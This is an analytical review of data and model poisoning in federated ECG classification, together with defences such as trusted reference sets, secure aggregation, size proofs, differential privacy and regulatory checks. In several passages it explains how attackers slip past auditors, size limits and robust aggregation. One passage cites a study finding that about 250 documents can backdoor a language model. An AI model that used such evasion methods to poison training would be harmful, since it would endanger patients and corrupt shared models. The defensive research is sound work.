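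When three hospitals reversed the signs of their updates, Bant's sensitivity for first-degree AV block, a delay between the atria and the ventricles, was 66.9%, compared with about 82% without an attack. On everyday photographs, its accuracy varied widely between rounds when the data were very uneven.

### Looking inside the model

Raza and colleagues use trusted ECGs to check how a site's model processes a recording, not how accurately it classifies it. Their method has five steps:

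1. The server trains a reference model on public ECGs.
2. It runs those ECGs through the model and records the activations in the last convolutional layer, near the end of the network. It stores them with the ECG and the model's score for its class.
3. It trains an auditor on these records. The auditor is a one-class classifier, which learns what normal examples look like and flags anything else.
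4. When a site sends its parameters, the server loads them into the reference model, runs a separate set of public ECGs and counts the records that the auditor flags.
5. The server rejects the update if the flagged percentage, h, is above a threshold, P.

The threshold comes from the reference model's own results:

P = h_test + α |h_test − h_train|

h_test and h_train are the percentages that the auditor flags when the reference model processes its test and training ECGs. In the ECG experiment, h_test was 15, the difference between h_test and h_train was 10, and α was 1, so P was 25.

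The experiment divided MIT-BIH beats among three devices, one of them malicious. Each honest device had 40% to 50% fewer examples of one class. The flagged percentages were:

| Attack by the malicious device | First honest device | Second honest device | Malicious device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 14.5 | 19.0 | 100 |
| Random labels and added noise | 10.2 | 14.5 | 100 |
| Added noise only | 13.3 | 22.1 | 100 |
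| Labels of two classes swapped | 12.1 | 21.3 | 47.7 |
| Four kinds of model poisoning | 9.9–10.2 | 9.7–11.7 | 96.1–100 |

The auditor detected every attack and accepted every honest update. But label swapping, the only attack in the list that left most classes unchanged, scored less than half as high as the others. An attacker who mislabelled only some of the beats in one class might well score under 25.

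One honest device also came close to the threshold, at 22.1. Uneven data may be the reason, since the auditor flagged only 3% of the honest device's records in an earlier test with similar data on each device. A specialist arrhythmia centre's data would differ from the public ECGs by much more than a shortage of one class, so it could easily exceed the threshold. Raising α to 2 would move the threshold to 35, which would protect such a hospital and still catch the label swapping seen here. At α = 4 the threshold would be 55, and the label swapping would pass.

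Raza and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a validated public dataset and a party that everyone trusts to hold it. They also say it isn't suitable where new classes keep appearing, such as in the detection of rare diseases, and that it can't detect small amounts of poison, which several colluding sites could combine. They tested only three devices with one attacker, and none of the attacks tried to evade the auditor, even though their threat model allows attackers full knowledge of it.

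The public ECGs apparently came from MIT-BIH, the same source as the devices' own data. That makes the task easier than in the five-hospital experiment, where the reference ECGs came from outside the federation.

### Giving rare arrhythmias enough weight

A test based on average error can approve an update that harms a rare class. Suppose 7 of 100 reference ECGs show atrial fibrillation. A malicious hospital labels its atrial fibrillation recordings "normal" but otherwise trains honestly. Its update reduces the error by 0.02 on each of the 93 other ECGs and raises it by 0.10 on each of the 7. The average error falls by 0.0116, so Bant would give the hospital a positive weight. If half the reference ECGs showed atrial fibrillation, the average error would rise by 0.04 and the server would exclude the update.

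The five-hospital experiment gave the rarer class extra weight in its training error. The server gets a similar benefit if it does the same when scoring updates, but half of the score then depends on 7 recordings, so a few unusual ones could change the result.

An undergraduate project from 2026 divided MIT-BIH beats unevenly among ten simulated sites. In each round, the server tested every site's model on a hidden reference set with equal numbers of each class, then changed the set for the next round. A site's score combined its accuracy over past rounds with how often it took part. Because the server measured accuracy itself, a site couldn't raise its score by reporting a false accuracy.

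With two of the ten sites malicious, the method's F1 for atrial premature beats, a rare class, was 0.951 under label flipping. Under a stealthier "sleeper" attack it was 0.867, with much more variation between runs. Every rule in the comparison, including FedAvg, Krum and the median, scored between 0.77 and 0.95 for this class. At this share of attackers, the hidden test was at best a moderate improvement on having no defence.

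These F1 scores would be lower in a clinic because the project measured them on balanced data. If a classifier detects 95% of atrial premature beats and mislabels 1.25% of other beats as atrial premature, its F1 is 0.95 when one beat in five is atrial premature, but about 0.60 when one beat in a hundred is. A balanced set is good for comparing updates, but the hospital also needs a test with a realistic mix of patients to know how many false alarms to expect.

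### Who supplies the trusted ECGs, and whom do they represent?

Public collections are the cheapest source of trusted ECGs, but an attacker can download them too. Raza and colleagues point out that a model can score well on test examples if its training data included them. A malicious hospital could add PTB-XL, correctly labelled, to its training data. Its update could then look helpful on the reference set while its own mislabelled ECGs still harmed the model. Zeno draws fresh examples each round, but this offers less protection if the attacker knows the whole collection.

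A private test set is harder for attackers to game. *FLTrust* suggests that the operator's staff create one, and cites Google, whose employees typed on its keyboard app to produce trusted examples. For ECGs, the federation would need patients' recordings, permission to use them and cardiologists to label them. A company that trained the first version of a model on its own clean data could reserve some of that data for testing updates. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) does this with 1,000 non-medical images, 100 for each class.

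If one member hospital supplies the reference set, it gains power over which of the others' updates the server accepts. Updates from hospitals with patients similar to its own will tend to score well, and mislabelled reference ECGs could lead the server to reject correct updates. *FLTrust* acknowledges that the method may fail if an insider poisons the reference data. It would be safer to assemble the set from several hospitals and have cardiologists from more than one of them check the labels.

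*Bant* argues that collecting a representative sample from every site is unrealistic and undermines the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. This objection is fair when the sites are thousands of phones, but five hospitals could more plausibly contribute a few dozen ECGs each from consenting patients. That would mean sharing far less data than pooling all their records.

The reference set needs to be representative, because a skewed one can look adequate until someone attacks. *FLTrust* tested this on images of colorectal cancer tissue in eight classes, with eight of 40 sites malicious. When one class made up 40% of the reference set, the error was 11% without an attack and 14% under an attack designed to beat FLTrust. When that class made up 60%, the error was 13% without an attack and 89% under the same attack. *KeTS* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, also identifies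 an unrepresentative reference set as FLTrust's weakness when sites' data are very uneven.

A small reference set is less of a problem than one with poor coverage, at least for some methods. On everyday photographs, Molodtsov and colleagues found that Bant performed steadily with 100 to 1,000 reference images. AutoBant, a variant that searches for the combination of weights with the lowest reference error, failed with 100. That may be why AutoBant did badly on the hospital ECGs, where it also had 100 reference recordings. When attackers flipped labels, it detected 96% of atrial fibrillation cases but wrongly flagged 35% of the other ECGs.

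However, 100 randomly chosen ECGs may contain none of the cases doctors most want to find. If an arrhythmia appears in one ECG in 200, a random set of 100 has a 61% chance of containing no example. The operators can fix this by choosing recordings deliberately, which isn't an option with the median or Krum because those methods don't use trusted recordings. If the set included the arrhythmia centre's rare rhythms, the centre's update could be given more weight for classifying them better. The set would also expose a hospital that mislabels those rhythms. But the operators can include only the conditions and patient groups they think of.

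### Triggers that the reference set doesn't contain

A backdoored model reads ordinary ECGs correctly, so Bant could give the malicious hospital its normal weight. Auditing activations might reveal something unusual if the backdoor also changed how the model processed clean ECGs, but Raza and colleagues didn't test any backdoors.

*FLTrust* tested a backdoor attack, and its results look better than this reasoning suggests. The attackers trained on examples with a trigger and multiplied their updates by the number of sites. Under FedAvg, the backdoor worked on 81% of triggered examples from phone motion sensors and 20% of the tissue images. FLTrust cut these rates to 1% and 3%, probably in large part because its rescaling step cancels the enlargement. When the researchers removed that step in a test on digits, the same attack raised the model's ordinary error from 5% to 94%. The experiment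 didn't cover a malicious hospital with a fifth of the weight, which might not need to enlarge its update.

Trusted ECGs are more useful against semantic triggers, such as pacemaker spikes, than against artificial ones. Fifty correctly labelled pacemaker ECGs would reveal a backdoor triggered by those spikes, provided the server measured the model's error on them separately. An artificial ripple of unknown shape is much harder to find because the operators would have to guess what to add to the recordings.

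All of these methods also require the server to see each hospital's update on its own, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

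## Can updates be checked when privacy protection hides them?

Hidden updates can be checked only in part. A cryptographic proof can show that an update is no larger than an agreed limit, which stops an attacker from taking over the model in one round. But it can't show that the hospital trained on correct labels, so a malicious hospital can still teach the model errors about rare arrhythmias by sending updates of ordinary size in every round. The alternatives either let someone see the updates or need more hospitals than most medical federations have.

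### What an update can reveal

An update is computed from patient records, so an attacker can sometimes use it to reconstruct them. *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging* describes how a curious server could do this with a gradient inversion attack. The server starts with a random image and label, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until that gradient matches the one a hospital sent. The resulting image may closely resemble a patient's scan.

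Researchers disagree about how often this would work in practice, as *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges. In the chest X-ray experiments of *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022), the high-risk site trained on one image for one step. A hospital that makes several passes over thousands of ECGs combines many patients' data into one update, which should make individual ECGs harder to reconstruct. But attacks have since progressed to large batches and to leakage that builds up over many rounds, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

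Most of this research concerns images. *TS-Inverse* (2025), an attack on forecasting models, reports no known earlier inversion study on time series, and a limited search found no study that rebuilt ECGs from updates. A rebuilt ECG could identify the patient. *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Rahmani, 2025) re-identified people from their ECGs with 85% accuracy in a test with 109 participants, though its method also wrongly matched 15.6% of the people who were not in its records to someone who was.

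### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation hides each update with random numbers that cancel when the server adds the updates together. Suppose three hospitals want to change one parameter by 0.09, 0.11 and 0.10, which they write as 9, 11 and 10. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. All arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, so −852 becomes 148.

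| Hospital | Its change | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +437, +250 | 696 |
| B | 11 | −437, +612 | 186 |
| C | 10 | −250, −612 | 148 |
| Sum | 30 | 0 | 1,030, which wraps to 30 |

The server gets the correct total, 30, and no other information about the three changes. In practice, the numbers are much larger, and the hospitals use new masks for every parameter and round. If a hospital loses its connection, a backup procedure lets the others remove its masks.

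Suppose hospital C is malicious and sends −90 instead of 10. The server receives 48 from C instead of 148, and both look like random numbers. The total becomes −70, so the average moves the wrong way, and the server can't tell which hospital caused it. The median, Krum, Bant and the activation auditor therefore don't work here. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) states that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and can't stop a site from submitting a malicious update.

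The server can still test the new shared model on trusted ECGs and cancel the round if the model gets worse. But hospitals usually join every round, and if the attacker does too, the server might have to cancel them all.

The privacy protection also has limits. If hospitals B and C cooperate, they can subtract their own changes from the total and recover A's. A malicious server can also send a model crafted to make the updates reveal more. *Harvesting Private Medical Images in Federated Learning Systems with Crafted Models* (2024) reports near-perfect recovery of private medical images with this method, despite secure aggregation.

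Homomorphic encryption is another way to hide updates. It lets the server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Federated learning with homomorphic encryption for secure real time ECG anomaly detection* (2026) tested it on PTB-XL. Encryption added 30% overhead when the simulated hospitals held different patients' records, and 456% when they held different parts of the same records. The encryption was meant to stop the server from reading the updates, and it does not keep poisoned updates out of the sum.

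### Proving that a hidden update is small

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, added a check to secure aggregation. Each site commits to every parameter change, w, by sending

c = gʷ hʳ

where g and h are public and r is the site's secret mask. The server can't work out w from c, and the site can't later pretend that it committed to a different value. Multiplying the commitments adds the values inside them, so the server can still obtain the total:

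c₁ × c₂ × c₃ = g^(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) h^(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

The site also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that the update lies within a set limit without revealing anything else about it. If the proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the site. The server also checks that the masks cancel, because a malicious site could otherwise corrupt the total by using the wrong masks.

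RoFL can limit either the change to each parameter or the length of the whole update. A limit on length alone can fail because the arithmetic wraps around. If it wrapped at 1,000, for example, the square of 100 would be 10,000, which wraps to 0, so a large change could appear to have no length. When RoFL limits the length, it therefore also makes the site prove that each parameter's change is small.

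The proofs require a lot of computation and data transfer, but hospitals can manage both. For a model with 262,000 parameters, a site with a fast computer needed 157 seconds to prove that its update was short enough, and the server needed about 20 seconds to check each site's proof. The upload grew to 75 megabytes, 72 times its normal size. For five hospitals and 150 rounds, that would add about 11 hours to training if the server checked the proofs one after another, and each hospital would upload about 11 gigabytes. Computing time and upload size grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model as small as Cardio-FL's, with 5,524 shared parameters, would need only about 11 seconds per round on the slower of the two test machines.

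When the limit applies to each parameter separately, the server can check only a random sample of parameters, chosen after the site has committed to its update. If at least 0.5% of the parameters break the limit, checking about 3,700 gives the server a one in 100 million chance of missing every violation. Sampling cut the site's time from 154 seconds to 9. An attacker who changed only a handful of parameters might escape detection, though Lycklama and colleagues think such an attack would be very hard to design.

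Later systems deal with sites that try to disrupt the calculation. RoFL abandons the round if the masks don't cancel, so a malicious site could stall training. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that finishes despite such disruption, using three exchanges of messages per sum. The best earlier system with this property, ACORN-robust, needs 9 to 13 exchanges for 1,000 sites. Armadillo's test settings allow for at most 5% of sites to be corrupt, but a single corrupt hospital in a group of five is 20%. EIFFeL, another system in Ma and colleagues' comparison, can check properties of an update other than its size. The work each site must do in EIFFeL grows with the square of the number of sites, which is a serious problem for thousands of phones but much less of one for five hospitals.

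With all these systems, a malicious site can still send any update within the limit. In the three-hospital example, a limit of 12 would rule out −90, but hospital C could send −12, which would make the total 8 instead of 30.

### What a size limit stops, and what gets through

Lycklama and colleagues measured how much an attacker can do within the limit. They trained one model on handwritten digits, with 30 sites per round, and another on everyday photographs, with 40 per round. One malicious site tried to make the model misclassify either a common kind of input, such as an ordinary 7, or a rare one, such as a 7 written in the European style.

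Without a limit on update length, the malicious site could plant its error in a single round by enlarging its update 30 or 100 times. A limit of 1.5 times the median length prevented this for both kinds of input. When the malicious site took part in every round, the limit also kept the attack's success below 10% for the common inputs.

With the limit in place, a site that took part in every round could still make the model misread half of the rare inputs after 75 rounds on digits and 500 on photographs. Honest sites had few such examples, so their updates did little to correct the error. Adding an artificial trigger to common inputs had a similar effect because it made them rare. An attacker could also follow the protocol and train on mislabelled data, which worked for rare inputs, though generally less well than altering the update.

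Lycklama and colleagues consider this a minor concern when the server picks phones at random, but hospitals usually join every round. The malicious site in these experiments also had only about 3% of the weight, whereas each of five equally weighted hospitals would have 20%. On digits, even the attack on common inputs succeeded more than half the time once 27% of the sites in each round were malicious. A size limit is still worth having in a hospital federation because it prevents the quickest and most damaging attacks, but it protects least against attacks on rare arrhythmias.

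### Trusted hardware and group totals

In principle, the server could run Krum or a cosine test on encrypted updates, but this is slow. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains that robust rules compare and sort numbers, and an encrypted comparison must always take as long as the hardest case, because its running time could otherwise reveal something about the numbers. Several systems do it anyway. For example, BREA and ByzSecAgg use rules similar to Multi-Krum, and ShieldFL measures cosine similarity under homomorphic encryption.

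Another option, used by a system called SEAR, is a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that even the computer's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. Hospitals would first check which program was running inside, then send their updates encrypted so that only this program could read them. The program could apply any test from the previous two sections, including one that uses trusted ECGs, and release only the combined model. This avoids most of the extra cryptography, but the hospitals have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever wrote the program. The tests also keep their weaknesses, so Krum would still reject the arrhythmia centre.

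The server could also apply secure aggregation within small groups and inspect each group's total. With six hospitals in three pairs, a test on trusted ECGs might show that one pair's total makes the model worse. If the server forms new pairs in the next round and the attacker's pair fails again, only the attacker was in both. The drawback is that changing the groups weakens the privacy. From the totals A + B, A + C and B + C, anyone can calculate A's update:

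A = ½ [(A + B) + (A + C) − (B + C)]

Updates change between rounds, so the result would be only approximate, but it would become more accurate if the hospitals' updates stayed similar. With five hospitals, pairing also leaves one hospital without a partner, which exposes its update.

### Several models and a vote

A federation can avoid inspecting updates by assigning each site to one group, training a separate model in each group, and using the diagnosis that most models predict. A malicious site can corrupt only its own group's model, so the operators can calculate how many malicious sites could be present without changing a given diagnosis.

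Let Δ(x) be the number of votes for the correct label minus the number for the most popular wrong one (less 1 if a tie would go to the wrong label). One attacker can take a vote from the right answer and give it to the wrong one, which reduces Δ by 2. The answer is therefore safe from m attackers if

Δ(x) ≥ 2m

and certified accuracy is the share of test examples that meet this condition. Suppose ten hospitals train five models in pairs. If all five models correctly report atrial fibrillation, two malicious hospitals can't change the result. If the vote is four to one, it is safe from one attacker, and if it is three to two, from none.

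Earlier work assigned sites to groups at random, which can leave a group with no examples of some classes. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates which sites have similar data and spreads those sites across different groups. The experiments used handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, with 100 simulated sites that each held only two of the ten classes. On digits, with 50 training images per site, certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five attackers, while random groups stayed above 80% with only up to two. An ordinary shared model had almost zero certified accuracy with a single attacker.

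This guarantee is the strongest of any method here because it holds no matter what the attackers send. However, it assumes that the attackers can't influence the grouping, and CARVY-FL groups the sites using one unmasked update from each. A malicious site could alter that update to get into a different group, and an honest site's unmasked update reveals something about its data.

Hospital federations are also too small for voting among separately trained groups. Five hospitals could form five groups only if each trained alone, which would no longer be federated learning. Voting works poorly for rare diagnoses too. If only the arrhythmia centre has enough examples of a rhythm, only its group's model will learn to recognize that rhythm, and the other groups' models will outvote it. Spreading similar sites across groups doesn't help when only one site has the examples.

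### Clipping plus noise

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one participant from the finished model. A training method, M, has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one participant and any set of outcomes S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. To achieve this, the server clips every update to a maximum length, C, and adds random noise to the total:

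new change = (1/n) [Σ clip(xᵢ, C) + noise], with a standard deviation of σC for each parameter

The same guarantee limits poisoning. Suppose that training without one hospital has a 1% chance of producing a model that misreads a particular patient's ECG. If ε is 1 for the whole of training, that hospital can raise the chance to at most about 2.7%, whatever updates it sends. If ε is 8, the limit is almost 3,000 times the original chance, which is too high to be useful.

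This defense works only if the privacy definition treats each hospital as a participant. Many medical systems protect individual patients instead, which limits the effect of one poisoned record but not of 15,000. Someone other than the hospital must also enforce the clipping, since a malicious hospital would skip it. RoFL's proofs could enforce it without exposing the update.

When few hospitals take part, the noise needed to protect a whole hospital is large compared with their combined updates. With σ = 1 and 5,524 parameters, the noise has a typical length of about 74C, while five clipped updates add up to at most 5C. Updates from a thousand phones could add up to 1,000C. Some of the noise averages out over many rounds, but five hospitals would probably have to accept either a poor model or a weak privacy guarantee.

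The measured loss of accuracy from privacy protection varies. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* lists a system that classified everyday photographs with 95.2% accuracy without differential privacy and 90.3% with it, at ε = 1. A drop of about five points in overall accuracy could hide complete failure on any class that makes up less than 5% of the data. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019), cited by Lycklama and colleagues, found that under-represented groups lose the most accuracy.

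By definition, differential privacy at the hospital level keeps the trained model nearly the same with or without any one hospital's data. If only one hospital has patients with a rare arrhythmia, the model can't learn much about it.

### Ledgers and verifiable schemes

*A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* proposes FedSecure-Chain, a system that documents training on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record in which each entry depends on the one before, so later tampering can be detected. The server sees the updates unmasked, screens them and combines them with a robust rule. For each update, it then records a hash, a short code that changes if the update, the round number or the site's identity changes. Only the server may write to the record, so a hospital would have to compare the recorded hash with its own to be sure the server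 logged the right update.

The evidence that FedSecure-Chain stops poisoning is weak. The researchers write that the attack success rates "were adjusted to scientifically realistic values" and that they adopted "expected" detection scores, so neither set of numbers counts as a measurement. The tests used breast tumour data from 569 patients, divided among ten simulated sites. The paper gives the cost of the public record as $0.05 per round in one place and $1.51 in another. The second figure averages the cost of four entries over ten rounds, so one entry in every round would cost about $3.78, which is still a minor expense for a hospital.

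*PoCQ* has better evidence. It works without a central server, and other sites check each update in four steps:

1. Each site publishes a hash of its update and the length of the change in each layer of the model.
2. Once all the hashes are in, it reveals the update to four to six other sites.
3. These sites compare the lengths and direction of the update with the median of the updates they hold, and publish their votes together with the numbers behind them.
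4. Anyone can recompute the part of a vote that concerns length. A site that rejected an update because of its direction has to reveal its evidence if the rejected site challenges it.

A site is permanently excluded if it provably breaks the rules, for example by copying another site's update or casting a vote that contradicts its own numbers. A site that sends unusual updates is only suspended temporarily, because an honest hospital with unusual patients might send them too.

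The experiments used images of colon tissue and 20 sites, four of them malicious. On uneven data, PoCQ excluded 93% of updates with added noise and 91% of those with reversed signs, and fewer than 1% of honest updates when there was no attack. But it excluded none of the updates from an attack called LIE ("a little is enough"), which keeps poisoned updates within the normal range. Those updates were closer to the median direction than honest ones were, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69 compared with 0.23. When eight sites reversed the signs of their updates, the model still reached 77.6% accuracy, but with ten it dropped to 13.2% and PoCQ rejected 96% of honest updates. None of the five poisoning attacks used false labels.

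The checks added only about 8% to the time each round took, but they weakened privacy. In a federation of five hospitals, having four reviewers per update would let every hospital see every other hospital's updates.

Lesaignoux and colleagues address the problem of a dishonest server. Their server sees all the updates and excludes those that point in an unusual direction. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it applied the agreed rule to every update and correctly added up the remaining updates. Hospitals can check the proof without seeing one another's updates or learning which ones the server excluded. Producing and checking the proofs took minutes, and the average loss of accuracy under attack was below 4%. The proof prevents a server from quietly replacing the combined model, but it doesn't show that the rule catches poisoned updates.

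Suppose an analyst relabels 300 recordings of atrial fibrillation as "normal". The hospital trains on them with the approved software, signs its update and sends it in round 40. The ledger proves that this hospital sent this update in this round and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the labels were right. Even FedPoP, which *PoCQ* cites as a system for proving that a site did the training, can't distinguish sound records from corrupted ones.

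The record could still help investigators trace the errors to a hospital and a round after someone discovers them. To do that, they would need the update itself, which can't be recovered from its hash, so someone would have to keep copies of the updates that secure aggregation is supposed to hide. To find the 300 false labels, a person would still have to read the ECGs at the hospital.

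## What must hospitals, manufacturers and regulators do around the training?

Hospitals need to check their labels before training, the manufacturer needs to test every new version on each diagnosis separately, and someone needs the authority to withdraw a version that fails. As of December 2026, the law requires parts of this, mostly in general terms. The EU provision that explicitly mentions data poisoning does not yet apply to medical devices, and the FDA addresses poisoning only in recommendations.

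| Stage | Safeguard | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a hospital | Verified identity, signed updates, a named person responsible for the data | Binding if the members put it in their contract |
| Preparing records | Comparing labels with signed reports, checking signals | Advice; an EU duty on training data starts in August 2028 |
| Combining updates | A cap on each hospital's weight | Research proposal |
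| Testing a version | Sensitivity and specificity for each diagnosis and hospital, on outside ECGs | Evidence of performance is binding; this breakdown is advice |
| Silent trial | Running the model on live ECGs without showing doctors the results | Advice |
| Monitoring | Reporting serious incidents, rereading ECGs the model cleared | Reporting is binding; rereading is advice |
| Withdrawal | Correcting or recalling the device, removing a hospital's influence | Corrective action is binding; most removal methods are research proposals |

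### Before the first round

A digital signature ties each update to a named hospital, which keeps out fake sites. But a dishonest analyst or an intruder with a stolen account can still send a correctly signed update from a real hospital, so the members' agreement should also cover the data. It could require notice whenever a hospital changes its export program or labelling supplier, let the coordinator suspend a hospital while its records are checked, and set how long the server keeps individual updates.

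Rereading a random sample of ECGs is a poor way to find a few hundred false labels. Suppose an analyst has falsely relabelled 300 of a hospital's 15,000 recordings. A sample of 200 would contain about four of them. But even without tampering, experts in radiology disagree on roughly 3% to 5% of cases, according to Abtahi and colleagues. If the rate for ECGs were also 4%, an auditor would dispute about 8 labels in a clean sample and 12 in the poisoned one, and chance could easily explain the difference.

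Comparing each training label with the diagnosis in the doctor's signed report is more effective. The two should match exactly, so a program can check all 15,000 recordings, and 300 mismatches would stand out. The check would also expose an export program that translates diagnosis codes wrongly, but it would miss a false diagnosis in the signed report. Because the analyst who runs the export could tamper with the comparison, someone else should run it on data taken directly from the ECG system.

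Software can also check the signals for errors such as a wrong voltage unit. In a correctly stored ECG, lead II equals lead I plus lead III at every moment, so a mismatch suggests a mislabelled channel. Swapped arm electrodes don't break this equation, but software can look for the upside-down P waves they cause in lead I.

The coordinator should also verify record counts, or cap the weight they can give a hospital. In the earlier example, a hospital that falsely reported 40,000 records had half the weight in a federation of five. A 25% cap would halve its influence and leave the other four with 18.75% each. With five hospitals, the cap can't go below 20% because the weights have to add up to one. A cap also does little to limit the influence of a specialist centre that holds most of the examples of a rare rhythm.

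### Before doctors rely on the model

Before release, the manufacturer should test the model on ECGs from hospitals outside the federation and report results separately for each diagnosis. It should also test the model on each member hospital's own patients, since a good average can hide a bad result at one hospital. Patients whose ECGs could contain a natural trigger, such as those with pacemakers, should be reported as separate groups.

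The number of true cases determines what such a test can detect. Suppose a sound model finds 95% of atrial fibrillation cases and a poisoned one finds 75%. If testers use 40 cases and investigate any model that misses six or more, they have a 96% chance of catching the poisoned model and a 1.4% chance of wrongly suspecting the sound one. If 2% of ECGs show atrial fibrillation, testers need about 2,000 unselected ECGs to find 40 cases. For a rhythm that appears once in 500 ECGs, they need about 20,000.

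In a silent trial, the model runs on live ECGs but doctors don't see its answers. This can reveal problems that arise from a hospital's own machines, filters or patients and don't appear in a stored test set. Someone still has to read the ECGs without the model's help to count the cases it misses. Few hospitals could wait for 40 cases of a rare rhythm, so stored ECGs chosen for their diagnoses are more practical for testing those rhythms.

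Abtahi and colleagues also recommend exercises in which security staff simulate poisoning. A federation could relabel 300 atrial fibrillation recordings in a practice run and see whether its checks find them. If the checks miss them, the members learn this before a patient is at risk. Neither this exercise nor the silent trial would reveal a backdoor with an unknown artificial trigger.

### After release

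A hospital has to look for model errors that its doctors would not otherwise see. In the earlier example, the poisoned model cleared 9,556 of 10,000 ECGs, including 50 missed cases of atrial fibrillation. Suppose a cardiologist rereads 1,000 cleared ECGs every three months and investigates after finding four or more missed cases. A sound model would trigger an investigation in about 2% of quarters. The poisoned model would have a 77% chance of triggering one in the first quarter and a 95% chance within two quarters.

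Running the previous version in the background could avoid most of that reading. The cardiologist would look only at ECGs that the old version labels atrial fibrillation and the new one does not. If the old version has the original sensitivity and specificity, that is at most about 340 of the 10,000 ECGs, including at least 40 cases the new version missed. The comparison fails if the old version learned from the same false labels.

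False labels also make rollback less useful. Operators can return to round 99 if an attacker began altering updates in round 100, but false labels that were in a hospital's records from the start have affected every round. The last clean version may then be one released before that hospital contributed them.

A more ambitious approach, called unlearning, tries to remove one hospital's influence from a finished model. After T rounds, the model is

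W_T = W₀ + Σₜ Σₖ wₖ Δₖ,ₜ

where W₀ is the starting model, wₖ is hospital k's weight and Δₖ,ₜ is the change it sent in round t. The server could subtract the bad hospital's terms. But this would not give the model that the others would have trained alone. From the second round onwards, their changes started from a model that already contained the bad hospital's contribution, and some of them were corrections to it.

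FedEraser, a method from 2021, aims to remove a site's influence by storing past updates and adjusting them with short periods of training at the remaining sites. It saves time in large federations, but the server must keep the individual updates that secure aggregation hides. Five hospitals with a small ECG model can retrain from the beginning, which removes the influence completely and needs no stored updates. If investigators have identified the 300 false labels, the hospital can correct them and keep contributing its other 14,700 records.

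### How solid is the case for a few hundred records and a year's delay?

Abtahi and colleagues make the most detailed argument for stronger rules. They drew on 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025 to construct eight hypothetical attacks on healthcare AI, but did not poison a model themselves. They conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough for an attack to succeed, whatever the size of the dataset, and that detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months.

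In the researchers' federated scenario, an attacker compromises one of 20 to 50 institutions that jointly train a pathology classifier. The altered updates pass through robust aggregation, and every member's model then misclassifies rare cancers. The researchers expect discovery to take more than a year because the fault is hard to trace to one institution. They rate their confidence as medium, meaning that studies in related fields support the scenario.

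The scenario rests on two studies. Bhagoji and colleagues, in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2019), showed that a single malicious site could make a shared model misclassify chosen inputs. Fang and colleagues, in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2020), designed malicious updates that got past the Krum, median and trimmed-mean defenses. However, 20% of the sites were malicious in their standard setting, compared with 2% to 5% in the pathology scenario, and their attack raised the overall error rate instead of targeting a rare class.

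The figure of 100 to 500 samples has weaker support. The table that Abtahi and colleagues compile gives a source for each type of model, and several of these sources don't match the claim:

| Claim | Cited source | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 100–500 images suffice for radiology and pathology models | *BadNets* (2019) | It tested handwritten digits and traffic signs |
| 200–400 images suffice for vision transformers | *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018) | It predates vision transformers |
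| 250 samples at one site suffice in a federation | *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) | It trained its models centrally |

The claim that dataset size hardly matters comes mainly from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which found that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. Abtahi and colleagues explain that three to five passes over the data turn 250 poisoned samples into 750 to 1,250 exposures. But those passes repeat the clean samples just as often, so repetition alone can't explain why the number of clean samples would hardly matter.

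It is plausible that a near-constant number of poisoned records is enough for a backdoor, because clean ECGs do little to correct it. This is much less plausible for ordinary label flipping, because correct labels counteract it. Averaging model updates across hospitals also makes poisoning harder. In Coduri's brain-scan experiment, one of four hospitals poisoned at least 30% of its scans, and the backdoor was still unreliable. In Abtahi and colleagues' example, 250 false records make up only 1.25% of the data at one of 50 institutions.

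Abtahi and colleagues state that they set the detection times by expert judgment, although their summary presents the 6 to 12 months as an empirical finding. The delay depends heavily on what a hospital monitors. A hospital that did the quarterly rereading described above would probably notice a large loss of sensitivity within six months, while one that monitored only overall accuracy might never notice it.

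### The defences they propose

Abtahi and colleagues group defences into four layers: monitoring, active measures such as robust aggregation, governance, and safer model design. For monitoring, they favour a system called MEDLEY, which runs several different models on the same case and shows where they disagree. Staff measure how often the models normally disagree, then look for a sudden rise, especially in one patient group or for one diagnosis. If they find one, they investigate whether the cause is poisoning, a change in practice or a better model.

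Overall disagreement between models would be a weak sign of poisoning in an ECG classifier. If two models normally disagree on 400 of 10,000 ECGs (4%), chance alone moves that number by about 20 either way. An attack that adds 40 missed cases would raise it to about 440, which is suspicious but not conclusive. Those 40 cases would be much easier to see among the ECGs that one of the models labels atrial fibrillation. The paper describes its MEDLEY configurations as unvalidated and leaves open how many alerts they would generate.

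The paper ranks robust aggregation as the primary defence for federated learning. This is an odd choice, because its federated scenario assumes the attack gets past robust aggregation, and elsewhere it calls such methods inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Its second choice, looking for anomalies in the gradients, requires access to the individual updates.

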